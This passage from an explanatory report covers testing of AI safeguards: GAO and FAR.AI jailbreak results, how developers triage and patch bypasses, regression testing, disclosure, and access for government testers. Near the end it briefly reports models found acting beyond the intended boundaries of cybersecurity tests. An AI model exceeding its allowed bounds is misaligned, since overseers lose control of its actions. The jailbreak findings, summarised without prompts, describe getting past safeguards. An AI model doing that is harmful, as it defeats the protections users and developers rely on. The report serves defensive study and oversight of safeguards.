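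Readers also can't use the results to rank the companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios and labeled the results with letters instead of names. With one scenario per platform, a difference between two results could come from the scenario, the platform or luck. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

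GAO succeeded on all four platforms, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Claude and GPT models it tested. The results may differ because GAO's testers needed only one plan each, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain. GAO's testers could also adjust their approach as they went, and the two groups may have tested different versions of the models.

### When someone reports a bypass

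Once a developer learns of a bypass, its staff try to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. Its severity depends on how many requests it works on, how useful the answers are, how much skill it takes and whether it is already public. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks that would help them agree on which reports are urgent. OpenAI also runs a 24-hour rapid-response programme.

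If the bypass is serious, the provider may need a temporary measure until it has a lasting repair. It can make a classifier stricter, restrict the accounts involved or limit access to the affected capability. It can also search its logs for other people who used the same method. A lasting repair usually requires retraining a classifier or the model. The developer then has to measure false positives again because they can rise, as they did with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier.

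The developer then adds the bypass to a collection of old jailbreaks, which it runs against every new version. This is called regression testing, and OpenAI used it for GPT-6 Astra alongside new rounds of automated red-teaming. Without it, the developer might not notice that a change that improves one control has brought back a weakness that was already fixed.

Regression tests also have to cover every kind of harm. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks in biology that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or larger number in each of the other four domains.

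People who find software flaws usually tell the maker privately and wait for a fix before they publish. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. Timm and colleagues took a similar approach, sharing full transcripts only with the affected companies.

The practice suits AI less well than conventional software, where a programmer can often remove a flaw by correcting the faulty line of code. Training a classifier on one jailbreak may block that exact wording while similar versions still work. Developers therefore have to test a repair on many variations, and the person who reported the bypass may be well placed to try them.

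### Access for independent testers

An outsider with an ordinary account can see whether a system answers, but usually not which control stopped a request. That makes it very hard to tell whether the controls share weaknesses. The provider may also suspend the account partway through the test. For more informative tests, the developer has to give testers access to each control separately, to classifier scores, and to a model without refusal training.

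Some developers have given government researchers access to their models and safeguards for testing. CyberScoop reports that, while AISI was testing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails, internal policies and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier system and to Claude at different stages of development.

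These arrangements are voluntary, so they can change at short notice. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports that the White House asked the two companies in September not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched all three models that month. A US official told *Politico* that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If a company withholds a model until its release, AISI cannot test it before the public gets it, however experienced its testers are.

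Testing before release in the United States also depends on companies' cooperation. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* describes a framework under which the government could test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but the government can apply pressure in other ways, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

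Compulsory access would stop a company from refusing a test it expected to fail, but it would also give testers models without safeguards, unreleased prototypes and working jailbreaks, all of which thieves would want. The tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests are deliberately run with lowered safeguards.

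Officials reportedly told companies that the American framework wouldn't cover open-weight models. Anyone can test these models without permission once the weights are public, but by then the developer can't withdraw them.
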